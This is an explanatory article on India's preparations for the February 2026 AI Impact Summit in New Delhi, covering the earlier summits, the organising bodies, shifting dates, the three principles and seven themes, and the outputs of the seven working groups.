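# India's preparations in January 2026 for the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi

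## The AI summit series and how India came to host in 2026

The AI Impact Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) that India hosted at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi, from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of government summits on AI that began in Britain in 2023, and a fifth is due in Geneva in 2027. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) organised the New Delhi summit around three principles and seven themes. During final preparations in January 2026, the Indian government was settling the programme, meeting Indian and foreign companies, and presenting the summit to other governments.

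### Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

The summit's name and focus have changed with each host. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including India and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration dealt mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The signatories said these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control.

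South Korea and Britain jointly chaired the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, which treated innovation and inclusivity as goals equal to safety. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. India signed only the ministers' statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reprints both of these main summit texts.

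The AI Action Summit followed in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with France and India as co-chairs and more than 100 countries represented. About sixty countries, including France, India and China, signed its closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, a review by MP-IDSA, a defence and security think tank in New Delhi, credits France with turning the series away from safety and towards economic opportunity. It also considers the result a reduction in ambition, since the Paris text gave AI safety only weak recognition. The turn towards development and deployment that critics and supporters later associated with New Delhi had therefore begun a year earlier, when India was co-chair.

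### From co-chair to host

India's role in the Paris summit was practical as well as ceremonial. Abhishek Singh of MeitY and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry co-chaired a working group on AI governance that met for seven months before the summit. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* lists its members as 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. Its job was to find points of consensus and to map the fields that AI governance covers, from technical standards to safety frameworks. A year later, according to Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit to Unite Nations, Innovators and Citizens* (2026), Singh was chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme at the centre of the New Delhi summit.

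The choice of India was quick and informal. Prime Minister Narendra Modi ended his closing address in Paris on 11 February 2025 by saying that "India would be happy to host the next Summit," according to the text published by the Prime Minister's Office. Business Recorder's *India to host next AI summit* (2025) reported that President Emmanuel Macron's office confirmed the same day that India would host. France welcomed India's hosting in the joint statement of 12 February, published by the Embassy of India, Paris (2025). None of these accounts mentions a rival candidate or a vote. The choice of France had been similarly informal, with the leaders in Seoul writing in their declaration that they looked forward to meeting there next.

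Modi's two speeches in Paris also set out much of India's later agenda. In the closing address, he asked that the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a coalition of governments that grew out of the G7, pay more attention to the priorities of developing countries. According to the Embassy of India, Paris' *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he also described India's shared digital systems for its 1.4 billion people, said India was building its own large language model, and offered to share the country's experience.

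### Who organised the summit

*India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a briefing dated 20 January from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, sets out the roles of four bodies. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), under minister Ashwini Vaishnaw and its most senior civil servant, secretary S. Krishnan, gave overall policy direction and coordinated the other ministries and the state governments. The IndiaAI Mission, a MeitY programme that funds computing power, datasets, Indian AI models, skills and safety work, shaped the summit's core themes. Software Technology Parks of India, which supports technology start-ups and exporters, was responsible for the exhibition that ran alongside the talks and covered more than 70,000 square metres. The briefing also lists Digital India, the government's wider programme for putting public services online, as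 the overall framework.

Foreign delegations dealt with a separate office, the India AI Impact Summit Secretariat. The Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting of the Democratizing AI Resources* working group describes the secretariat's work for that group, one of seven made up of governments and international organisations. The secretariat invited delegates to a 90-minute online meeting on 6 November 2025, registered them, sent them a note on the issues and gave them a week to return written comments. Its e-mail addresses belonged to IndiaAI, which suggests that it was part of the mission or closely tied to it.

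This arrangement affected the summit's content because the ministry that convened other governments to discuss fair access to AI was also responsible for building up India's own AI industry. The press office openly linked the two, writing that the summit would turn global discussions into development outcomes "aligned with national priorities". Any host has its own interests, but here the international and domestic programmes also shared staff, themes and an exhibition to showcase their work.

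### The timetable and the moving dates

OdishaBytes' *India to host next global AI summit later this year*, written just after the Paris meeting, quotes Krishnan as at first expecting the summit within the year. The plan had moved to 2026 by June 2025, when MyGov, the government's participation website, ran a consultation on the AI Impact Summit 2026 from 6 to 30 June (*Public Consultation*, 2025). MeitY presented the logo and the main side initiatives on 18 September, according to Digital India's *Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives for the India-AI Impact Summit 2026 unveiled*. Regional conferences ran in eight Indian states from October to January, and the working groups began meeting online in the autumn. In January 2026, Modi met Indian AI companies, Vaishnaw visited Davos, and a day-by-day agenda was published.

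An October notice from the Embassy of India, São Tomé, *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2025), gives exact dates for the summit. The dates changed twice before the end of January. Krishnan announced the December change at a press conference, which the public broadcaster covered in News On AIR's *India to host AI Impact Summit in February next year* (2025).

| Announcement | Dates given for February 2026 | Source |
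|---|---|---|
| Embassy notice, 13 October 2025 | 19–20 | Embassy of India, São Tomé |
| Circular for the meeting of 6 November 2025 | 19–20 | Government of India |
| Press conference, 29 December 2025 | 15–20 | News On AIR |
| Agenda as of 16 January 2026 | 16–20 | Press Information Bureau |

The main diplomatic meetings stayed on 19 and 20 February, the dates the embassy had announced in October, though the differences between published dates probably confused people booking flights. MP-IDSA was still giving 19–20 February in a review that mentions events of December. The January agenda put the opening ceremony, the leaders' plenary and a round table of chief executives on the 19th, and a meeting of the GPAI Council on the 20th. The programme had grown to include earlier days, with an exhibition from the 16th, the release of casebooks on uses of AI on the 17th and a research symposium on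 the 18th. It is less clear why 15 February was dropped. The January text says that the programme begins with an "India Innovation Festival", but the daily schedule has no entry for one, so the 15th may have been its day in an earlier draft.

Other details were still changing a month before the opening. On 20 January the press office expected more than 400 exhibitors and over 150,000 visitors. The next day, the Press Information Bureau's revised *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) gave a lower figure of over 300 exhibitors from 30 countries, dropped the visitor forecast and marked the numbers as tentative.

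The last change came during the summit, when the organisers kept the exhibition open for an extra day, 21 February, after heavy public demand. The formal proceedings followed the January plan, and Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026) includes an official notice of 20 February that the summit had "concluded today". Both end dates are therefore in use, the 20th for the conference and the 21st for the event as a whole.

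### The "first global AI summit in the Global South"

Nearly all the official publicity, including both of the press office's January briefings, called the New Delhi meeting "the first global AI summit to be hosted in the Global South". The Global South is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. It has no agreed list of members, and the term generally excludes rich countries in those regions, such as Japan and Australia.

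India is the first country in the Global South to host a summit in this series. The earlier hosts were the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. Only South Korea's status could be questioned, because of its location, but it is a wealthy industrial economy. India co-chaired the 2025 summit, which was held in Paris.

The claim that New Delhi is hosting the first global AI summit in the Global South does not hold for AI summits in general. GPAI, an intergovernmental body, held its own summit in New Delhi in 2023, and Kigali, Rwanda, hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in 2025. The Indian embassy in São Tomé contradicted itself in a notice that called New Delhi the "first-ever global AI summit hosted in the Global South" and, in the next sentence, listed the Global AI Summit on Africa among the meetings on which New Delhi would build.

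The phrase can perhaps be defended. The Kigali summit focused on one continent, and GPAI is a membership body that does not include China, so neither meeting was global in quite the way the Bletchley series aims to be. But the slogan omits those distinctions. MP-IDSA worded the claim more carefully, writing that New Delhi would be the first "in a series of global AI summits" to take place in a Global South country. Digital India's September notice about the logo was also more careful, saying only that a Global South nation was hosting the summit for the first time. The broader version prevailed, and the public broadcaster repeated it on the opening day in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 begins in New Delhi* (2026).

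Developing countries took part in the summits from the start. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda joined the Bletchley Declaration. But they had much less say among leaders. The ten countries whose leaders signed the Seoul Declaration were the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Ministers from India, Kenya, Nigeria and other countries signed a second text a day later. The main novelty of 2026 was that a developing country chose the themes, appointed the working group chairs and set the agenda on its own authority.

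### Compute, foundation models and digital public infrastructure

India used that authority to put access to AI near the centre of the programme, and its officials repeatedly use three technical terms when arguing for it. *Compute* is the computing power needed to train and run AI models, usually supplied by specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). A *foundation model* is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks, such as translation, medical advice or customer service. *Digital public infrastructure* means shared digital systems open to everyone; the standard Indian example is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets people send money between accounts in real time.

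In its note for the November working group, the secretariat argues that compute, good datasets, advanced models and skilled people are concentrated in a few places, and that countries without them risk being left out of the benefits of AI. It adds that some countries have shown with digital public infrastructure that open access to basic digital resources lets many others build on them. It suggests that governments could therefore treat the basic resources of AI the same way, as "shared global Public Goods".

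The comparison with payment software fits datasets and openly published models better than it fits compute. A second user of a dataset or model costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from the first. A GPU that is training one team's model, however, is not available to another, and somebody has to buy the chips and pay for the electricity. A government can open up data and models largely by deciding to publish them, but wider access to compute needs a budget and, across borders, an agreement on who pays.

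## The agenda in three principles, seven themes and three aims

The summit's organisers called its three principles Sutras and its seven themes Chakras. On 21 January 2026 the minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, added three aims: impact, accessibility and safety. The principles and themes fit together fairly well, but the aims match them less closely and leave out the environment.

### The three Sutras

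The terms Sutra and Chakra come from Sanskrit. IndiaAI's *About the Summit* describes Sutras as guiding principles, or threads that hold wisdom and action together. MP-IDSA traces the Chakras to the seven energy centres of the body in ancient Indian philosophy, and considers the vocabulary a serious attempt to make the AI debate less abstract.

The summit's official background note defines the three principles most fully. *People* means that AI must serve humanity "in all its diversity", which covers human development, inclusion across languages, genders and disabilities, and safe and trusted deployment. *Planet* means that AI systems should use fewer resources and that people should use AI to protect the environment, cope with climate change and make scientific discoveries. *Progress* means sharing the benefits of AI, with wider access to datasets, compute and models, and more use of AI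 in health care, education, government and agriculture.

The note does not formally sort the seven themes under the three principles, but the definitions make it easy to do so. Human Capital, Inclusion, and Safe and Trusted AI belong under People; Resilience and Science under Planet; and the two themes on AI resources and social good under Progress. Science is an awkward fit for Planet because much research has nothing to do with the environment.

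### The seven Chakras

Each Chakra had its own working group. The remits in the table follow the background note and the Press Information Bureau's briefing of 21 January.

| Chakra | Official remit | An illustrative question |
|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | Fair access to AI skills and retraining, and support for workers whose jobs change | Who pays to retrain a call-centre worker whose job AI takes over? |
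| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI designed from the start for different languages, cultures and abilities | Can a blind farmer who speaks only a local language use a government chatbot? |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Practical safety and governance frameworks, and technical tools for oversight that every country can use | How can a health ministry with no AI specialists test a diagnostic tool before hospitals adopt it? |
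| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | AI that uses less energy and works where resources are scarce | Can a useful model run on an ordinary computer in a town with power cuts? |
| Science | Faster discovery, and fairer access to data, compute and research capacity | Can a small university check a result that a rich laboratory obtained with AI? |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Fair and affordable access to the basic resources for building AI | Can a start-up in Kigali rent GPUs at a price it can afford? |
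| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Finding AI uses that work and spreading them | Why does a crop-advice service that works in one district never reach the next? |

Official documents did not always list the themes as the table does. The background note, which still carries the summit's original dates, calls the last theme simply Social Good and describes it in terms of the public interest. By January, the theme's title began with Economic Growth. A Press Information Bureau release from December 2025 left Science out of its list of Chakras.

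The January briefing also named a benefit for India under six of the seven themes. Democratizing AI Resources, for instance, was meant to widen access for Indian start-ups, researchers and public institutions, and Science was meant to strengthen India's standing as a contributor to global research. These themes could therefore benefit India even if the governments in their working groups agreed on little.

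### The three aims of 21 January

Vaishnaw explained the three aims in Davos, according to an agency report in The Free Press Journal, *World Economic Forum 2026 Davos* (2026). Impact meant using AI models and applications to raise efficiency and productivity, with a multiplier effect for the economy. Accessibility was meant to benefit India and the Global South in particular. Vaishnaw compared it to the payment system UPI and said the world was looking to India to see whether it could create a similarly cheap and scalable "stack", or set of shared systems, for AI. Safety covered guardrails, guidelines and safety features, and he said the regulatory and safety stack should also be built in India.

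Four of the themes each serve one aim directly. AI for Economic Growth and Social Good serves impact, Inclusion and Democratizing AI Resources serve accessibility, and Safe and Trusted AI serves safety. Human Capital only partly fits impact. Training helps people use AI productively, but the theme also covers job losses and unfairly shared gains, and higher productivity can make both worse. Science fits partly under impact and partly under accessibility. IndiaAI also lists poor reproducibility among the problems for the Science group, meaning that other researchers often cannot repeat a result, and none of the three aims covers this problem.

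The Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency theme has the weakest connection to Vaishnaw's aims. IndiaAI bases the theme on the enormous amounts of energy and water that large models need, but the aims, as reported, do not mention energy, water or climate. Planet, one of the three founding principles, therefore has no aim of its own. Smaller, lighter models would help accessibility, but a country can also widen access by building more data centres and burning more fuel.

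The government's own figures show how easily this theme could become one about growth. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), published on 8 February, lists "Measurable Outcomes in Efficient AI Development" in its Resilience section. The first is a projected rise in India's data-centre capacity from about 960 megawatts to 9.2 gigawatts by 2030. Another entry gives the sums that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have promised to invest. These numbers measure how much computing India will host, not how efficient it will be, and a nearly tenfold increase in capacity makes the environmental problem that the theme was meant to address more urgent.

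The three aims were probably never a fixed formula. In its briefing of the same day, the Press Information Bureau said the summit would focus on global collaboration, responsible and ethical AI, and faster adoption. The National e-Governance Division, a government body, posted Vaishnaw's remarks under the title *India to Showcase AI Impact, Sovereign Models and Safety Frameworks*. This third list has "sovereign models", meaning models under Indian control, where accessibility might have been. Sovereignty and accessibility are different goals, because an Indian-owned model can be closed and expensive while a foreign one is free to download.

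### From Safety to Action to Impact

The first summit had a narrow purpose. *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists five objectives, four of them directly about frontier AI safety: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, and joint research. The fifth was to show how safe development would allow people to use AI for good. The Seoul summit's official title named the city but no theme. The French chose "Action" for the Paris summit's title. techUK, a British trade association, lists five tracks for Paris: jobs, trust, AI in the public interest, innovation and culture, and global governance.

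Several of these subjects became Chakras, but global governance, the subject of the group India had co-chaired for Paris, did not get its own. The background note covers it mainly under Safe and Trusted AI, which is subtitled "Technology-Led Governance for All". India and France presented the summit's new name as the next step after the old one. According to the Press Information Bureau, they called their joint event at the United Nations on 16 December 2025 "From Action to Impact".

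Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, was blunter in *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), an interview with CSIS, a Washington think tank. He said the organisers had "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety and other issues" towards what AI could do for human development. Later he gave a more balanced definition, saying the summit would look for ways to increase AI's positive effects on people and contain the negative ones.

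Officials used "impact" in at least two other senses. Vaishnaw used it mainly in an economic sense. *About the Summit* contrasted it with political statements. It said that governments had already made many high-level commitments on AI, that a gap remained between those commitments and reality, and that New Delhi was to bring "demonstrable impact". The difference matters when judging the summit, because governments could keep every promise they made there without raising productivity, and productivity could rise while many people lost their jobs.

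### The arguments for and against the new name

The best argument for "Impact" is that most countries' first problem with AI is getting it and using it. Krishnan's examples were medicine and teaching. A country with too few doctors can get better results from the ones it has if they use AI to help with diagnosis, and it misses that benefit every year it goes without. MP-IDSA gives figures on how uneven access is. People speak more than 7,100 languages, but AI works in only a few of them. Only 10 per cent of the grants for AI projects that address the UN's development goals went to organisations in low- or middle-income countries.

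Krishnan's interviewer, Gregory Allen, cited an October 2025 Pew survey in which 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 19 per cent of Indians. Krishnan thought the difference was partly because AI threatens white-collar work, which makes up a smaller share of jobs in India.

There was also reason to be tired of declarations, since only a quarter of the countries that signed up to UNESCO's recommendation on AI had put its policy tools into practice, according to MP-IDSA. Writing after the summit in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Nidhi Singh credited New Delhi with prioritizing questions that the earlier, safety-oriented summits had not.

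The main objection to the agenda is that it is too broad to commit anyone to anything in particular. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, that the themes "may be intentionally broad but can appear unfocused". They connect this to India's wish to lead countries that depend on neither Washington nor Beijing while it relies on American technology companies for infrastructure. Broad themes suit a host in that position because hardly any government or company will object to "inclusion".

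They are also suspicious of the word "access". In their view, democratizing AI could mean challenging the few companies that control compute and data, or it could mean only "more compute, and everyone gets an LLM" (a large language model). Their example is UPI, the payment system that Vaishnaw held up as a model. It is an open public system, but Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate payments on it. UPI is a success by Vaishnaw's standard, because it gave a vast number of people a cheap way to pay. But it did much less to stop large companies from controlling the market, and the concentration of AI in a few hands is the problem this theme should solve, according to the background note.

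A narrower agenda makes promises easier to check but does not make them binding. MP-IDSA recalls that 16 technology companies signed safety commitments in Seoul, which included publishing the risks they would consider intolerable, and anyone can look up whether a given company has done so. Deshmukh and colleagues criticise those commitments because they are voluntary, deal with a small set of future risks and let companies carry on as before. The Indian agenda's breadth was probably a lesser weakness than its lack of targets, since seven themes could have produced seven checkable promises if each had come with a target.

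### What would count as meeting each aim

None of the aims had a target in January. The Press Information Bureau's briefing promised an emphasis on "measurable social and economic outcomes" but gave no measure. Its dates are for events, and its numbers are for things like exhibitors, prize money and the more than 700 session proposals. It said MeitY would integrate the summit's outcomes into existing national programmes, which covers only India, but it named no body responsible for the aims themselves. By contrast, in the same remarks in Davos, Vaishnaw set dated targets for Indian chip manufacturing, which was to reach the 7-nanometre generation by 2030 and the more advanced 3-nanometre generation by 2032.

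A reasonable test of impact would be how many AI projects grew from a trial into a regular service, and what changed for the people using them. IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group* names this "pilot-to-scale" gap as the problem to solve, but does not say how many projects should make that move or by when. The planned casebooks would be a useful record of how AI is used, but that is not the same as measuring results. The February document does include one measure of results, productivity gains of "up to 30–50%" from AI advice to farmers in some state projects. The figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group or an explanation of the measurement method.

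Accessibility would be the easiest aim to measure. The government could have set targets for the price of an hour of computing, the number of foreign researchers using shared machines, or the languages in which a model must work well. The briefing says only that access should be "equitable and affordable for all". MP-IDSA, which is generally sympathetic to the summit, called the roadmap for this theme vague and proposed a shared pool of computing power for researchers in the Global South. The proposed AI version of UPI was also at an early stage. When Allen asked in December how AI might work with India's digital public infrastructure, Krishnan replied that there were not "very many obvious use cases immediately", though he thought lending to small traders based on their payment records was promising.

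Meeting the safety aim would take published tests, a decision about which systems have to pass them, and an organisation to run them. The IndiaAI Safety Institute was a candidate to run the tests, but the January briefing does not mention it. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, had pointed out in autumn 2025 that the institute was missing from the agenda. Meeting Vaishnaw's own criterion, that the safety stack should be built in India, would do little to show that the tools worked. The Safe and Trusted AI theme was supposed to give every country the means to oversee AI, so a better test would be whether a regulator in a country with no safety institute could use the Indian tools to find a dangerous fault in an AI system.

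## How the seven working groups turned themes into proposals

A working group for each of the seven themes had to prepare something for the summit, such as a set of principles, a guide, a network or an online platform. An Indian chair and partner countries led each group. They had little time, as the group on access to AI resources held its first online meeting on 6 November 2025 and the groups presented their results in New Delhi about fifteen weeks later, on 18 February 2026.

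### From an issue note to a presentation

In the access group, the summit secretariat started the process with its issue note, the online meeting and a week for written comments, so the host wrote the first text that other governments saw. The group's chair, Saurabh Garg, the top civil servant at India's statistics ministry, nonetheless considered the process bottom-up. According to Singh and Garg's *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (2026), an interview for Carnegie India, the group shaped its agenda through consultations, bilateral talks and contacts outside official channels, rather than starting from the positions of the leading AI countries. The host could have written the first note and still changed course after hearing the replies, but a week is a short time for a ministry with no AI specialists to reply.

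Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras who chaired the safety group, described the next step, drafting, in Singh and Ravindran's *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), another interview in the same series. His group started with a base document containing principles from India's AI governance guidelines, which he had also helped write, and revised it over several rounds. He remembered discussions about wording and mechanisms but no disagreement about substance.

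He also explained that the text stayed general because almost none of the countries that supported it would have supported a prescriptive one. The same reasoning probably applied elsewhere. The leaders' declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), uses the word "voluntary" for at least one output from every group.

In January the groups met in Indian cities, with some delegates attending in person and others online. These meetings came late, leaving the human capital group six weeks before the presentation and the resilience group about four. The presentation opened the summit's third day, according to the National e-Governance Division's *India’s vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey* (2026).

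### Who could join

When his interviewer, Nidhi Singh, mentioned the diversity of stakeholders, Ravindran corrected her. "No companies were part of the working group," he said, only countries and international organisations. The governance group India had co-chaired for Paris was broader and included companies and civil society.

Ravindran was speaking about his own group, and official descriptions of the groups in general are a little looser. Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Hyderabad* (2026) lists "experts" as well as governments and international organisations. The experts probably contributed without being members. In Lucknow, for example, the organisers hoped countries and experts would both work on the group's proposals, according to *IndiaAI convenes hybrid working group meeting on AI for economic growth* (2026), a report in the trade publication Elets eGov.

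Companies and the public could attend the open parts of some January meetings. Indian start-ups, industry bodies and research institutions took part in the Lucknow meeting, and IndiaAI used its *Science Working Group* page to invite people to register for the public event in Mumbai. The chairs also had experience outside government. Debjani Ghosh, who chaired the economic growth group, had run Intel's South Asian business and Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association.

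Excluding companies let governments discuss AI without the firms that hope to sell it to them. But the companies that own most of the world's computing power and leading models had no part in agreeing the proposals. Their absence matters more for a plan to share computing power, which depends on someone supplying that power, than for advice on training workers.

### Chairs, meetings and results

The table gives each group's leadership, its January meeting and its main output. A dash marks an unconfirmed entry.

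| Working group | Indian chair | Partner countries | January meeting | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | T. G. Sitharam | — | Guwahati, 5–6 January | Principles for reskilling; playbook on workforce development |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Rajesh Aggarwal | — | Hyderabad, 16 January | Platform for exchanging experience |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Balaraman Ravindran | Brazil, Japan | Chennai, 10 January (probably) | Trusted AI Commons; guidance note on governance |
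| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | Pankaj Agarwal | France | Bengaluru, 20 January | Principles on efficient AI; playbook on infrastructure |
| Science | Abhay Karandikar | Canada, Singapore | Mumbai, 8 January | Network of AI-for-science institutions |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Saurabh Garg | — | — | Charter on the diffusion of AI; MAITRI, a platform for sharing resources |
| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Debjani Ghosh | Netherlands, Indonesia | Lucknow, 12 January | Global AI Impact Commons |

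The Chennai entry is an inference. Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Chennai* (2026) gives the date, and Ravindran's institute is in Chennai.

At least three of the chairs (Garg, Karandikar and Agarwal) were secretaries, the most senior civil servants in their departments. Agarwal was in the most delicate position because his department, the Ministry of Power, has to plan for the electricity that new data centres will use, while his working group was looking for ways to make AI use less. He had good reason to take the problem seriously, though his ministry could also meet the demand by building more power stations.

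### What the January meetings discussed

The human capital group met first, in Guwahati, in the north-eastern state of Assam. Two senior state government officials, the director of IIT Guwahati and a joint director of IndiaAI spoke at the opening. The Press Information Bureau (2026) wrote that the meeting should inform "national-level deliberations and policy outcomes". This purpose is surprising for part of an international process, and suggests that the organisers also used the group to prepare India's own skills policy.

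Two days later scientists, officials and technologists met at the IIT Bombay Research Park in Mumbai to discuss how AI could speed up scientific discovery and turn it into solutions for society, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026). Karandikar's group argued for open, transparent and fair collaboration between countries because, according to IndiaAI, unequal access to compute, scattered data and uneven research capacity shut many countries out of AI-driven science and leave them dependent on the few that lead it. The group proposed shared standards and joint governance, which cost less than new computers but can't substitute for them.

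The resilience group met at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, with a public event, *From Scale to Resilience*, attended by Karnataka's chief secretary. KIAC, a centre at the institute that helped to organise the event, describes it in *From Scale to Resilience* (2026). The group started from a projection in IndiaAI's *Resilience, Innovation, & Efficiency Working Group* that data centres will use nearly 3 per cent of the world's electricity by 2030. It wanted developers to treat efficiency as a design goal, through lighter models, better use of computing power and sustainable infrastructure. The aim was practical as well as environmental, since a model that needs less power is also easier to run in a poor country.

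### From stalled pilots to the Global AI Impact Commons

The economic growth group shows most clearly how a theme became a proposal. It began with the "pilot-to-scale" gap, the failure of successful trials to spread. IndiaAI attributes this gap to lack of capacity, scattered knowledge, incompatible systems, and conflicting incentives. The group proposed that countries share what they had learned, so that others could adapt proven solutions instead of paying to repeat the same experiments.

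The organisers of the Lucknow meeting on 12 January wanted members to move closer to agreement on the group's themes and contribute to its output. Abhishek Singh, head of the IndiaAI Mission, gave the keynote, and Ghosh and Harry Verweij, a Dutch ambassador-at-large, also spoke. India was leading the search for good examples, and Elets eGov reports that the organisers also wanted to present India's own AI projects as examples that others could scale up.

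Ghosh later described the group's debates in *India's AI Ambitions and the Road to Viksit Bharat* (Singh and Ghosh, 2026), an interview published in July. The main difficulty was defining the "impact" in the summit's title, which meant something different to nearly everyone in the room. Without a shared definition, a government could run a pilot and call that impact. The group discussed more demanding measures, such as whether a project had improved people's livelihoods or helped them live longer in good health.

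Members also noticed that the examples they exchanged were mostly about technology and rarely about the people using it. They settled on some design principles: a project should start with a person and a problem, and the technology should be safe and trustworthy enough that users hardly notice it. Ghosh said every country agreed on this approach. Agreement may have been easy because the principles rule out very little.

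The group's answer to the scaling problem was the Global AI Impact Commons, a voluntary online collection of case studies from different countries. Ghosh reasoned that African countries, India, the Netherlands and Indonesia were all doing good work, but "in bits and pieces". A shared collection would spread the know-how and connect the people behind the projects. Governments sent in stories, and the group rejected many of them because they described an innovation without showing what it had achieved. Ghosh did not say how many the group rejected or how it checked the results that governments reported.

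The Commons opened at the summit with more than 80 stories from over 30 countries, on subjects from agriculture to the courts. Singh and Ravindran give the example of an official with a particular goal for schools, who could search it for AI systems that have helped elsewhere. Ravindran added in June that the team was working with philanthropic funders of projects in the Global South, who might be able to pay for a successful project to be copied.

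The latest available count, from July 2026, matches the launch figure. Ghosh said growth was still to come, and that the team was trying, before the 2027 Geneva summit, to make countries understand what the Commons was and how it could help them. She proposed to judge the Commons by how many countries adopted one of its stories at home and how many contributed their own. These are much better measures than page views or the size of the collection, but she gave no results for either.

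The Commons mainly deals with one of the group's four barriers, scattered knowledge. A district hospital that reads a case study about a successful diagnostic tool still needs money, trained staff and records in a format the tool can use. Ghosh made a similar point when she talked about what separates an AI laboratory in Bengaluru from a farmer. In her view, India's UPI payment system and Aadhaar digital identity scheme reached almost everyone because they were simple to use, solved a problem people cared about, and provided a small shared base that others could build on. AI tools would also have to fit into farmers' existing routines, and the farmers would need connectivity and some training.

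Another weakness of collecting only successes is that a government whose pilot has stalled would learn at least as much from failed projects, which governments have little reason to submit. Singh, introducing Carnegie India's collection of essays in April, raised the possibility that the Commons could join a list of "well-intentioned but underutilized multilateral initiatives". It was still unclear from Ghosh's account two months later whether that would happen.

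As far as the official results show, the group also did not turn its discussion of impact into a formal standard. Judging by their titles, none of the twelve items listed in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* at the end of May 2026 is a definition or measure of impact. The closest thing to either is the selection of stories.

### What four other groups produced

The science group proposed a network of research institutions. *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes it as a virtual network that connects universities with industry through a shared digital platform. Members would exchange methods, pool resources, publish open results and look for research partners and funding. Singapore expected the network to link existing scientific programmes and add to them.

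This fits the group's complaint that research capacity is scattered, and a small university could gain a good deal if a richer partner actually shared its computers. The published aims include less on reproducibility, one of the group's original concerns, although publishing data and methods openly would make results easier to check. Singapore's ministry said that the summit had endorsed the network's establishment, while the leaders used the weaker phrase "take note". In June, Ravindran was still calling the network "proposed" and said that everyone would have to see how it took shape.

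The human capital group wrote guiding principles for reskilling and a playbook on developing an AI workforce. Only the principles appear in IndiaAI's list of outcomes. Both were meant to help governments plan for changes in work, and Singh thought it valuable that a global summit had given workers' transitions a formal place. But in the interview published in July, Ghosh said that India still had to "figure out how to do reskilling at scale". She expected most white-collar workers to frame a task, let AI do much of it, and then check the result, and she doubted that schools were preparing children for this. Reskilling at scale needs courses, teachers and employers willing to pay, so principles are of limited use.

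The inclusion group's proposal was the least developed when the leaders met. In their declaration, they noted "the development of" an unnamed voluntary platform for exchanging knowledge and methods that could help AI reach more people. The official list of outcomes includes an "Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI", which is probably the same project or its successor. The platform also overlaps with the Global AI Impact Commons. For example, a project that lets blind farmers use a government service could appear on either, and keeping two collections would work against the groups' shared aim of bringing scattered knowledge together.

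The resilience group produced voluntary principles for resilient and efficient AI, and a playbook on infrastructure. The leaders endorsed the principles more strongly than most of the other proposals, recognising that they "would guide us" towards efficient systems, but described the playbook only as a reference resource. Singh called the principles an early attempt at shared expectations on sustainability. They also responded to a problem that the summit made more pressing, because companies used the event to announce more than $200 billion in AI investment, and plans for many new data centres followed. Since the principles are voluntary, they can do little to change a project once the construction contract is signed.

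There is little public evidence of what happened to these four sets of proposals after the spring. IndiaAI's list includes an item for each of the groups, so their work outlasted the summit, but the list doesn't show who has used it. The summits have no permanent organisation to look after such projects, and the host changes each time. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a policy brief from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argues for connecting the summit's results to UN discussions through the UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI. This would give the proposals a more lasting home, but it would also put them before a larger membership that had no part in drafting some of them and might want to renegotiate the text.

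### How many countries took part

Eight days before the summit opened, the Press Information Bureau announced that over 100 countries had "engaged" through the working groups. It did not list them or explain what counted as engagement. The origin of another figure, "112 countries and international organisations", is unclear. Because it includes organisations, the number of countries could be below 100.

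The larger figure of 100 countries is plausible and covers all seven groups together. Singh and Garg report that the access group had over 30 countries and several international organisations. If the other six groups were about the same size, the seven had a little over 200 places for countries, and each of the 100 countries would have joined about two groups on average.

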